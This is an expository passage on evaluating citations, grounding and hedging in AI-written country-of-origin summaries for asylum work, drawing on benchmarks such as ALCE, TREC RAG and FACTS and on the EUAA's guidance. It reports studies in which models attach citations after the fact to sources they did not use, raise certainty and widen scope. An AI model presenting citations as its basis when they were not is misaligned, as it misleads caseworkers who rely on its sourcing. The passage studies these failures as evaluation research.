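Rashkin's annotators needed more than four minutes for each news summary, even after practice. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates this checking with a benchmark called ALCE, which has 3,000 questions from three existing collections. The system being tested finds passages of about 100 words in Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages, writes an answer and cites the passages by number. An entailment model then checks the citations.

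Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if the passages *P* entail the sentence *s*, and 0 if they do not. For a sentence *s* with a set of citations *C*:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

ALCE's citation recall is the average score of all sentences in the answer. A sentence without a citation scores 0, so the measure is close to the EUAA's minimum rule. The software checks each sentence against all its cited passages together, so two passages can each support half of the sentence.

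Citation precision is a measure of superfluous citations, and ALCE finds these with a removal test. A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

In words, the passage does not support the sentence by itself, and the other passages still support the sentence after the evaluator removes it. Then:

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

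The answer's citation precision is the share of its citations that pass. For example, the sentence "Police arrested forty protesters on 3 May and released them the next day" might cite a report of the arrests, a report of the release and an article about the protesters' demands. Both reports pass because, although neither supports the whole sentence alone, removing either would leave the sentence without full support. The article fails because it adds no support for the arrests or the release.

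The removal test goes wrong when sources overlap. If a COI researcher adds a second report to corroborate the arrests, either report can be removed because the other remains. The test then counts both as irrelevant and lowers the score, although the sentence needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE can wrongly penalise citations that support only part of a sentence. They point to a better rule from Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study in which people graded the citations of commercial AI search engines. Under that rule, a citation that supports part of a sentence passes if all the citations together support the whole sentence and no single one does. But software at the time could not reliably recognise partial support.

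Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's judgements matched those of human annotators in 85% of cases for recall and 78% for precision. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant. The scores are also easy to inflate. A system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result scored almost 99% on both recall and precision, but its answers contained less than half as many of the correct facts as ChatGPT's. An evaluator who uses citation scores should therefore also check what the summary covers.

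### The EUAA's own example

The EUAA's methodology contains a model summary that an assessor can test in the same way. It explains how an insurgent group recruits fighters, using six invented sources labelled A to F. Sources A to D describe the group in general terms. Source E is the testimony of one 22-year-old recruit, and source F is about a farmer whose tribal elders took their community into the insurgency. The summary has four sentences and 13 citations.

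| What the sentence states | Sources cited | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The group has a hierarchy, with a leadership council, specialised commissions and local structures | A, C, D | 3 of 3 |
| Two reports gave examples of recruitment through village madrassas (religious schools) and mullahs | A, C | 2 of 2 |
| Different sources indicate that recruitment usually happens via local commanders | B, C, D, E | 3 of 4 |
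| Sources also mention the role of clan, tribal or community elders | B, C, D, F | 3 of 4 |

The citation of source E in the third sentence fails. The recruit described how two friends introduced him to a local commander, which does not support the statement "according to source E, recruitment usually happens via local commanders". The other citations support the sentence without it, so it is irrelevant under the removal test. The citation of source C in the last sentence also fails, because the source mentions clan and tribal loyalty but not elders. The summary therefore scores 100% for recall and 85% (11 of 13 citations) for precision.

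That result depends on how literally the assessor reads the sources. Source B names "local commanders or village elders" as the recruiters without indicating which is usual, so a stricter assessor would fail it too, leaving 10 of 13. An even stricter assessor might also reject source D, which names the "local commander or strongman", and source C, which names the "local operational cell or commander", because neither phrase establishes that commanders usually do the recruiting. The third sentence would then have no support, and all four of its citations would fail.

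The result also depends on whether the assessor treats "different sources indicate" as part of the claim. If so, none of the four citations supports the third sentence by itself, because no single source can show that different sources agree. But the sentence is still supported when any one of them is removed, so all four count as irrelevant. The same happens in the last sentence. In the second sentence, both citations pass because "two reports" requires both.

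| How the assessor applies the test | Sentences supported | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support is enough | 4 of 4 | 13 of 13 |
| Removal test, ordinary reading | 4 of 4 | 11 of 13 |
| Source B must also show what is usual | 4 of 4 | 10 of 13 |
| "Commander or strongman" does not establish "commander" | 3 of 4 | 8 of 13 |
| The number of sources is part of the claim | 4 of 4 | 5 of 13 |

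The most generous row uses the rule that Gao and colleagues gave their human annotators, which passes a citation that at least partially supports its sentence, provided the sentence as a whole is fully supported. A summary that the EUAA offers as a model could therefore score anything from 38% to 100% for precision, depending on the rule. The rule also affects scores for real systems. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 has a citation precision of 40% under ALCE's rule and 72% under a revised one. An evaluator who publishes a precision score has to publish the rule too, including whether assessors should ignore phrases such as "different sources indicate".

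### When a footnote only illustrates

A drafter could defend source E as an illustration, because the recruit's story is a concrete case of a pattern that sources C and D describe in general terms. Human-rights reports often combine a general finding with individual testimonies. The EUAA accepts incidents that illustrate a wider trend and does not always require drafters to corroborate each one. Gao and colleagues also chose not to require the smallest possible set of citations, because human writers often add redundant sources for credibility.

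The EUAA's summary doesn't show that source E has a different role. The third sentence cites four sources by letter, which suggests that all four describe what usually happens. On an ordinary reading only three do, and on a strict reading at most two, so a caseworker who counts the letters would overestimate the evidence. The EUAA's own checklist for reviewers includes a question about whether the footnotes justify words such as "several" or "many".

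The drafter could fix this by putting the testimony in its own sentence: "Recruitment usually happens via local commanders (sources C and D). One recruit said that friends had introduced him to a commander (source E)." Source E now fully supports the sentence that cites it, and the reader learns about the friends, whom the original summary leaves out.

A workable rule is therefore that every citation must support its statement unless the text marks the citation as an example, which a phrase like "for instance" would do. Writers could then illustrate a point without implying that an anecdote shows how often something happens. This rule is stricter than the EUAA's, which only sets a minimum of one reference, and the EUAA's own example would fail it twice.

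### Whether judges agree about support

An entailment check is useful only if someone can reliably decide what a passage supports. The largest comparison of human and model judges comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged 45 systems on 36 topics. They rated whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence citing it.

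On 22 topics, human assessors graded the statement-citation pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. They agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs. Given how often each used the three grades, they would agree on about 34% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. The humans found no support for 35% of the pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict first and agreed with it 72% of the time. Some of that increase probably came from assessors deferring to the verdict they had seen, so the higher agreement is poor evidence that GPT-4o was right.

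Another person then judged 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among the pairs that assessors had judged unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result does show that the human verdicts were an unreliable standard, but one person made all the new judgements, and the sample excluded mistakes that the assessor and GPT-4o shared.

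The errors would matter in asylum work. GPT-4o failed to distinguish police from security specialists, and in a COI report, whether police or private guards beat a protester affects whether the state was responsible. GPT-4o also overlooked claims at the end of a sentence and gave partial credit to passages that merely had a similar theme. The human assessors missed information in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally rated a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it, perhaps because they already believed it.

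Human and model scores still put the competing systems in much the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 means an identical order). Errors on individual sentences partly cancel out over hundreds of judgements. A model judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two tools but not to decide whether a particular summary is fit for a caseworker. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but an evaluator would need to compare them with careful readers again.

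To save money, NIST's assessors judged only the first citation after each sentence, although systems could cite up to 20 passages. In the EUAA's example, they would have checked sources A and B twice each and never opened source E. The next round kept this restriction (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). It is reasonable when the goal is to rank systems, but a COI reviewer who checked only the first source in each footnote would miss padding among the later ones, where writers are most likely to put it.

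The TREC scores also show how often systems break the EUAA's simplest rule. Precision counts only sentences with a citation, while recall counts all sentences. One of the organisers' baseline systems, which used GPT-4o, scored 0.65 for precision and 0.40 for recall. Since the assessors judged one citation per sentence, the gap means about two in five sentences had no citation.

Model judges did better in a medical study. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system that writes medical questions, collects models' answers, splits them into statements and checks each statement against the cited sources. GPT-4's verdicts on the sources agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance, and short medical claims may be easier to judge than a summary of a civil war.

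### How well models cite their sources

In 2023, citation support was poor. On ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's citations had a recall of 74% and a precision of 73%. These fell to 51% and 50% on questions that began with "how", "why" or "what" and needed longer explanations. Such questions are more like COI questions, and GPT-4 did no better on them even with four times as many passages.

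Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they used SourceCheckup to test five leading models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The final version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Nature Communications, 2025), concludes that the models had significant limitations in providing trustworthy references. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarizes the results as showing that a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even for models that retrieved documents before answering.

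These tests used models that are now several generations old. The more relevant evidence comes from "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compares 14 models on whether their links work, whether the linked pages are relevant, and whether those pages support the facts cited to them (factual accuracy). The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the lowest of the three scores for every provider. It also fell as the agents searched more, while the other two scores stayed stable. This is a problem for COI work because researchers should consult a wide range of sources, and a model that does so may cite more sources but write a less accurate report.

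It is still worth checking whether links work, and software can do this easily. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks for research agents do not verify that cited addresses exist, and finds that high-stakes fields are the most vulnerable to this problem. It also cites results from two of those benchmarks. On DRBench, which has 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks use different tasks and grading, so the gap between 94% and 65% does not show which systems are better.

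Even 94% is low when every statement must be supported by its citation. If errors were independent, a summary with 20 citations would have a 29% chance of containing no faulty ones. At 78%, the chance would be below 1%. A human reviewer would still have to check every footnote, but could use a model judge to decide where to start.

Part of the difficulty is that many of these agents use one model to search, another to take notes and a third to write the report, so the third may cite a page it was never given. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces errors in three open systems back to the stage that caused them. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem moved from invented content in the early stages to wrong citations by the coordinating agent. The system with a smaller model invented content at every stage. This suggests keeping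 the original passage attached to each note, so that the model writing the report can check the note against it.

### Whether the model used the source

A citation can support a statement even if the model didn't use the cited document to write it. Rashkin and colleagues trained small models to answer questions without seeing the documents that contained the answers. Between 22% and 25% of the models' interpretable answers still passed the "according to" test against those documents.

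Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation as one where the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They call it "post-rationalisation" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

To test for this, they used Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They collected its answers to questions from a public dataset and extracted short cited phrases, usually two to four tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of another document, where it had no factual context, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words instead of using the document's content.

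When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had rated it as relevant but not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common.

The 57% figure is the trap's success rate in one kind of document, for one model from 2024, so it doesn't mean that 57% of a model's citations are unfaithful. The test also doesn't show what the model relied on. Adding a phrase to a relevant document may change how the model processes it, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge when they call for studies of the model's internal states. The experiment does show that Command R+ could attach a citation because a phrase matched.

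ALCE scores cannot show whether a model relied on the sources it cites. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote answers with citations. The researchers removed the citations and had a much smaller model add new ones. The new citations had lower recall (55% against 61%) but higher precision (66% against 58%), and the combined score was practically the same. The smaller model had not written the answers, so its citations could not show what Llama had relied on.

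Citations added after a statement is written can hide one-sided research. A model that already has an answer may look for documents that agree with it and pass over the others, a habit ACCORD fears in researchers who know what the evidence is supposed to prove. The model's memory may be out of date too. Human researchers also remember a fact first and look for the reference later, and the EUAA has no rule against it. A reader who opens every footnote has little reason to care when the citation was added, because they can see whether the passage supports the statement, but most readers check only a few footnotes, if any.

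Evaluators can test whether a model relied on the source it cites by changing the source and running the model again. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model should then either change its statement or draw on other evidence. For example, if a report gives 40 deaths, the evaluator changes the number to 70. A model that still writes 40 and cites the altered report did not take the number from that report. The test works for numbers, dates and names, and needs no access to the model's internals. It is harder to apply to a sentence that combines four sources, because keeping the sentence may be justified when only one of them changes.

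### Whether the citation leads to the origin

None of these benchmarks measures whether a citation leads to the primary or original source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their definition and assumed that the system's designers would choose trustworthy sources. In two of ALCE's three collections, every passage comes from Wikipedia, which the EUAA gives as an example of a dubious source. A system could get a perfect score on those two collections without citing anything that a COI researcher would accept as an original source.

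A support check doesn't show how far a cited page is from the original source. In one of Thakur and colleagues' examples, a system wrote that the actor Jake Gyllenhaal had reportedly felt the age gap between himself and Taylor Swift, and cited a web page. The page supports the sentence, but it took the claim from Us Weekly, which had it from an unnamed source describing what Gyllenhaal had said. The page is therefore three steps away from Gyllenhaal, the only person who knew how he felt. For a claim about a massacre, the EUAA would want the drafter to trace the information as far back as possible, partly to avoid round-tripping, in which secondary sources cite one another and old information looks new.

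The EUAA does not expect drafters to reach the primary source every time. In one of its examples, a COI unit interviews an eyewitness and publishes a report. The eyewitness is the primary source, but other researchers cannot reach that person, so they should cite the unit's report, which is the original source. They should not cite a second unit's report that quotes the first, because it is further removed from the event. To pass, a statement must therefore cite the earliest source that its writer could have used.

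An evaluator could test this with a fixed set of documents that includes both original reports and later ones that repeat them. Before any model writes a summary, the evaluator records which document each claim came from. The score is then:

origin rate = supported citations that lead to the earliest available source / all supported citations

The calculation excludes unsupported citations because they already count against the summary elsewhere. A summary that cites a newspaper when the original human-rights report was available would lose a point, even though it would pass every support check. When only the newspaper is available, the summary should pass if it names the report the newspaper relied on. If the model searches the open web, the assessor would have to look for the original report. That search is slow, which is probably one reason benchmark designers have not included this check.

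## Synthesis: when a summary may say what no single source says

Some statements in a summary can't be traced to a source because no single source contains them. For example, if four annual reports each give one year's casualties, a reader wants to know whether casualties are rising, but that may not be stated in any of the four.

The EUAA distinguishes synthesis, which only groups what the sources state, from COI conclusions, which add new information about the country. "Sources A, C and D describe a leadership council" is synthesis because it adds nothing to what those sources state about the insurgents. The EUAA writes a COI conclusion as A + B + C = D, where D is the new information.

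Conclusions are optional. Drafters who draw them have to observe six limits:

- The report makes clear that the conclusion is the drafter's own.
- It concerns the country, not the situation of an individual applicant.
- It describes a general pattern and leaves room for exceptions.
- It rests on referenced information in the report, without speculation.
- It is a reasoned evaluation and not the drafter's opinion.
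- It contains no legal terms about protection and no advice on how to interpret the evidence in law.

None of the 22 questions on the EUAA's checklist for reviewers is about whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Anyone testing model summaries for this has to write their own check, and the EUAA's two worked examples are a good place to start.

### Rising casualties

In Example 7, several sources agree that an armed conflict caused around 100 civilian casualties in 2014, 300 in 2015, 500 in 2016 and 800 in 2017. The EUAA concludes that casualties "steadily increased" during the past few years. It treats this as a conclusion because the sources gave only annual figures.

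A grounding test should pass this sentence. Anyone who accepts the four figures must accept that each is higher than the last. The word "around" matters little, because the order holds as long as no figure is off by more than about 23%. "Steadily" is correct if it means "every year" and roughly correct if it means "at an even pace", since the yearly increases were 200, 200 and 300. But the assessor has to consider all four figures together. One who opened only the first citation, as NIST's did, would fail the sentence, because one year's figure cannot show a trend.

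The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the sources counted casualties the same way every year. If a monitoring group opened new field offices in 2016, it might record more casualties even if the fighting had not changed. A safer version would be "The recorded number of civilian casualties rose every year from 2014 to 2017." This follows from the figures alone, and it will still be right when "the past few years" no longer means 2014 to 2017.

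### How insurgents recruit

In Example 8, the EUAA concludes from the six invented sources that insurgent recruitment "usually happens via local community, military or religious structures". It explains that it deduced this pattern from different examples, that nothing contradicted it, and that no source describes the pattern as such.

An entailment test would probably pass this conclusion too, but for a poor reason. According to source C, the local cell or commander is normally the base of recruitment. If so, military structures alone make it true that recruitment normally happens via "community, military or religious structures", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. A judge could therefore pass the conclusion without considering whether religious structures matter.

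Most readers will take the sentence to mean that all three routes are usual, but the sources disagree about that. Source A reports that insurgents "often" recruit in religious schools or through mullahs, while source C says only that religious leaders and schools "can also play a role". The EUAA's wording would pass a grounding test, but a good test should reject it for omitting this disagreement.

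The new idea in Example 8 is that the recruitment routes have something in common. A drafter could keep that idea and still give each route its own weight: "These accounts suggest that the insurgents recruit mainly through existing local networks. Commanders are the usual recruiters (sources C and D). Religious schools and mullahs also recruit, but the sources differ on how often (A and C)."

Both examples are fairly easy because the premises nearly entail the conclusion. Suppose instead that three former prisoners, each from a different prison, describe guards beating new arrivals. Their accounts don't establish that guards commonly beat new arrivals across the country, and that claim would rightly fail a grounding test. The sentence "Former prisoners from three prisons describe such beatings, so the allegations are not confined to one prison" would pass. A caseworker would like to know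 more, but whether a summary can generalize from three prisons to all of them depends on how many other prisoners someone interviewed and what they said.

### What grounding benchmarks do with inference

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with 1,719 tasks. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. Model judges disqualify answers that do not address the request, so vague replies cannot score well. They then fail any answer that contains even one claim the document does not support. The score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

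Two of the original three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. "Supported" meant that excerpts from the document fully entailed the sentence. The judges could combine several excerpts, but they had to be very strict and could use outside knowledge only if it was trivial.

Under these instructions, the casualty trend passes and the claim about all prisons fails. The instructions have no label for a reasonable inference that falls short of entailment, even if the writer marks it as an inference. The benchmark also contains few such inferences, because its designers removed requests that needed mathematics, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning. A high score shows that a model can keep to a document, but is weak evidence that it can draw sound conclusions from several documents that disagree.

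*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which keeps the tasks but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 69%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62% and GPT-5.1 50%. These models are now a year old. The best score in the first version was 84%, but the judges have changed, so the lower scores are not evidence of a decline.

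The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Their precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 answers that people had found ungrounded and failed 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 passed 22 and failed 69. If the judges made errors at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, and a score of 74% would mean that about 90% were grounded. A model whose answers were all ungrounded would still score 42%, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, so the error rates probably vary from model to model. These scores are a poor guide to how often a summary contains an unsupported claim.

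*CalBrief* (2026), a newer benchmark, is closer to the COI problem. It tests whether the conclusions that models draw from a package of research papers correctly state the strength and scope of the evidence. *CalBrief* argues that neither claim verification nor citation checks cover this. The benchmark is only a pilot, with 16 packages and 96 conclusions, and its papers are about AI.

### Widened scope

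A strict assessor would reject a sentence that turns "some soldiers" into "soldiers", or "may" into "is". But the sentence shares almost all its words with the source, so a hurried person or a lenient model judge can easily accept it. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) calls this error overclaiming, defines it as overstating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, and notes that it has no dedicated metric.

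The largest study of widened scope comes from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

- A claim about particular people or a stated share of them becomes an unquantified claim about a whole category, which linguists call a generic.
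- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one case, a trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

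Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as generalised if its conclusions contained any of these broad forms. The table gives the number of generalised texts per 100 medical abstracts. The last column shows the results for a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
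| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee prompted six of the ten models to be accurate, and overall this roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The prompt made summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

For 100 full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which are written by specialists for specialists. These were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. Other human authors are less careful. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers make claims about "AI" as a whole after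 testing particular models.

Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether a claim was broader than the original, not whether the broader claim was justified. A change of tense can also be harmless in medicine, where a drug that worked last year will probably work this year, but it is more serious in COI. Changing "police detained protesters in March 2022" to "police detain protesters" turns a report of an event into a claim about a continuing practice and removes the date. A shift from description to recommendation would break the EUAA's ban on policy guidance.

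Readers may also take a generic more broadly than its writer intended. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate scientific claims in different wordings. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more widely applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave still higher ratings. A caseworker or a model judge could therefore read "soldiers take bribes at checkpoints" as a claim about nearly all soldiers when the author had a few reports in mind.

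### Lost hedges

No study appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's design on newer models. The closest is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured certainty instead of scope. Models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrote the scientific ones as news, and simplified the medical ones for patients. A model judge then chose which text in each pair expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original.

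When rewriting science as news, GPT-5.4 changed the expressed certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in just under 70%. The same judge found a change in 24% of news texts that people wrote about the same findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different information and aims.

Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 was an exception in the news task, raising it in 15% of cases and lowering it in about 31%. An entailment check cannot detect lowered certainty. "The army shelled the hospital" entails "the army may have shelled the hospital", so a summary that casts doubt on a well-documented attack will pass. A test therefore has to check whether a summary raises or lowers the certainty of each source statement it reports.

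Errors can also build up when models summarise other models' summaries, as some research agents do. In the medical task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

Instructing a model to preserve certainty reduces distortion but does not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn: keep the meaning, do not hallucinate, and do not change the certainty. Together, they reduced distortion in news rewriting from 64% to 42%. The last instruction made rewrites raise and lower certainty about equally often, so the average looked right even though about four in ten rewrites still changed the certainty. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of clinical texts, reports similar results. One model, gpt-oss-120b, preserved the stated uncertainty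 in 44% of cases when summarising, and in 56% with a more guarded prompt. Most of the errors turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one.

The studies conflict over temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a setting of zero for important work, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a setting of zero increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% in every model they compared. The two teams tested different models and measured different things, so a COI unit should test both settings on its own documents before choosing one.

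### Opinions reported as facts

EUAA drafters must attribute a source's assessments, feelings and opinions to that source. If a monitoring group concludes that an attack on a market was deliberate, they should write "the group concludes that the attack was deliberate". The BBC and EBU list failure to separate opinion from fact among the faults of AI answers.

Citation tests are badly suited to checking this rule. Suppose a summary reads "The attack was deliberate" and cites the group's report. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, an assessor asks whether "According to the report, the attack was deliberate" is true. It is, so the sentence passes even though the summary left out "according to the report".

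FACTS has the opposite gap, because its instructions list opinions among the sentences that need no support. A judge could therefore exempt a model's own remark that "the government's response was inadequate". An evaluator has to ask separately whether each sentence is an assessment and, if so, whether the text identifies whose it is.

### The requirement

A summary meets the requirement for synthesis if every statement about the country that no single cited source makes satisfies these conditions:

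1. The wording marks it as the summary's own inference.
2. The summary cites all the passages it rests on and states any assumption needed to connect them.
3. The passages and assumptions together entail it.

In the notation used for citation recall, the third condition is φ({*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, *A*}, *d*) = 1, where *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the cited passages, *A* represents the stated assumptions and *d* is the inference. The EUAA's bans on legal terms and on conclusions about individual applicants also apply.

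The assessor first looks for one cited passage that supports the whole sentence. If there is one, the sentence is not an inference and needs only the ordinary citation test. Sentences that only count or group sources need no label either. The table applies the requirement to sentences that might follow the EUAA's four casualty figures. It assumes the grounding judge has all four reports.

| Sentence in the summary | Grounding test | Requirement |
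|---|---|---|
| "Taken together, the four reports show that recorded casualties rose every year from 2014 to 2017" (all four cited) | Pass | Pass |
| "Recorded casualties rose every year from 2014 to 2017" (only the 2017 report cited) | Pass | Fail: no label, three premises missing |
| "Taken together, the four reports show that the army is targeting more civilians" (all four cited) | Fail | Fail: the figures do not show who caused the casualties or why |
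| "Casualties will probably rise again" (all four cited) | Fail | Fail: no label, speculation |

For simple arithmetic, the label matters little when the figures are in the previous sentence. But a short summary often leaves the figures out, and then the label is the only sign that no source reported a trend. The citations let the reader recover the missing details. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) consider being able to recover details more important than how much a summary removes.

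The second condition is stricter than the EUAA's rule, under which a conclusion must rest on referenced information in the report but need not point to it. Example 8 refers only to "the information", so it would fail until the drafter added references. The references should also point to the passages that contain the evidence, because a source's own summary may overstate it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of claims in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions. The executive summary of a human-rights report may also make stronger claims than the body of the report.

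An assessor must also look for evidence the summary left out. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), a report can present mixed evidence as decisive even when each of its claims has support. If the set of documents is fixed, the assessor can search it for passages that contradict the inference, and fail the inference if the summary omits them.

People find it hard to judge the strength of a claim as a whole. Belem and colleagues' annotators, asked to choose the more certain of two texts, agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). Narrower questions should help, such as whether the inference covers the same people, places and period as its premises, and whether it keeps words like "some", "often" and "reportedly". An assessor can answer most of these by comparing the inference with its premises line by line.

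The third condition rules out much ordinary reasoning, such as generalizing from three prisons to the whole country. Drafters can still write that the accounts "suggest" a wider practice, but no entailment test can determine whether three accounts are enough to suggest it. It is better to have assessors who know the country comment on such sentences than to grade them pass or fail.

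## Sourcing: choosing and describing sources

A summary can pass every test of citation and inference and still mislead because its sources are poor. A model that accurately cites a militia's press release passes the citation test even if the militia often lies. COI researchers have to assess each source before they use it and warn readers of weaknesses that affect the information.

### Five questions about a source

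EUAA researchers assess a source by asking who, what, why, how and when. EASO's *Practical guide on the use of country of origin information* (2020), a handbook for officials who examine claims, gives the fullest version:

- Who is providing the information? Researchers look at the source's reputation, expertise, known biases and working conditions, and at whether it is anonymous.
- What are they providing? It may be an eyewitness account, a press release or an opinion piece, with more or less documentation behind it.
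- Why are they providing it? They may want to inform, campaign or raise money.
- How did they gather and present it? Researchers check whether the methods are clear, the language is neutral and the information is traceable.
- When did they gather it, and when did they publish it?

EASO excludes a source only if it has a vested interest in the outcome of an individual application, so a source with a campaigning purpose can still be used. An exiled party's report on arrests of its members could count as country-of-origin information, but a letter the party wrote to support one member's appeal could not. EASO also distinguishes sources from the databases that collect them, so a summary that credits a claim only to ecoi.net has not named the claim's source.

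The text of a document often doesn't answer these questions. An article about a massacre may not reveal that its publisher belongs to one of the warring parties. Retrieval software can make this worse by giving the model a passage from the middle of a report without the author's name or the date. Anyone testing a tool should first check that each passage keeps these details, because the model cannot assess the source without them.

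### Why there is no ranking

The EUAA, EASO and the Home Office all reject a fixed hierarchy of sources, such as one that always ranks United Nations reports above government statements and government statements above newspapers. Such a hierarchy would make sourcing easy to test. According to the EUAA, international organisations and NGOs may be more valuable on the general human-rights situation, and local news agencies or experts may be more valuable on particular events. A source that is wrong about one subject may also be right about another, and the Home Office adds that a good record on one subject does not guarantee accuracy on the next.

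The EUAA asks for as wide a range of sources as possible, with different viewpoints, rather than a ranking. It mentions governments, the media, international organisations and NGOs. The range has to be wide on each topic, not just across the bibliography. The Syrian Network for Human Rights noted that the agency's Syria report relied on one database. This may be justified if nobody else records incidents across the whole country, but a reader who only counted the names in the bibliography would not notice it.

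### How the Strasbourg judges weigh reports

The European Court of Human Rights set out its criteria for assessing sources in *NA. v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment about a Tamil man whom the UK wanted to return to Sri Lanka. The court considers a source's independence, reliability and objectivity. For a report, it also considers the author's authority and reputation, how serious the investigation was, whether the conclusions are consistent, and whether other sources corroborate them. It also considers whether the author is present in the country and able to report from there.

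On this last point, the judges thought that states could often provide highly relevant material through their embassies, and that this was even more true of UN agencies, which have direct access to the authorities and can inspect sites that states and NGOs may not be able to. This rough ranking depends on access, which an organisation can lose. The court's 2011 judgment in *Sufi and Elmi v. the United Kingdom* quotes a statement by the World Food Programme, a UN agency, announcing the temporary closure of six offices in southern Somalia after threats and attacks. A fixed high score for UN agencies would not have reflected that loss of access.

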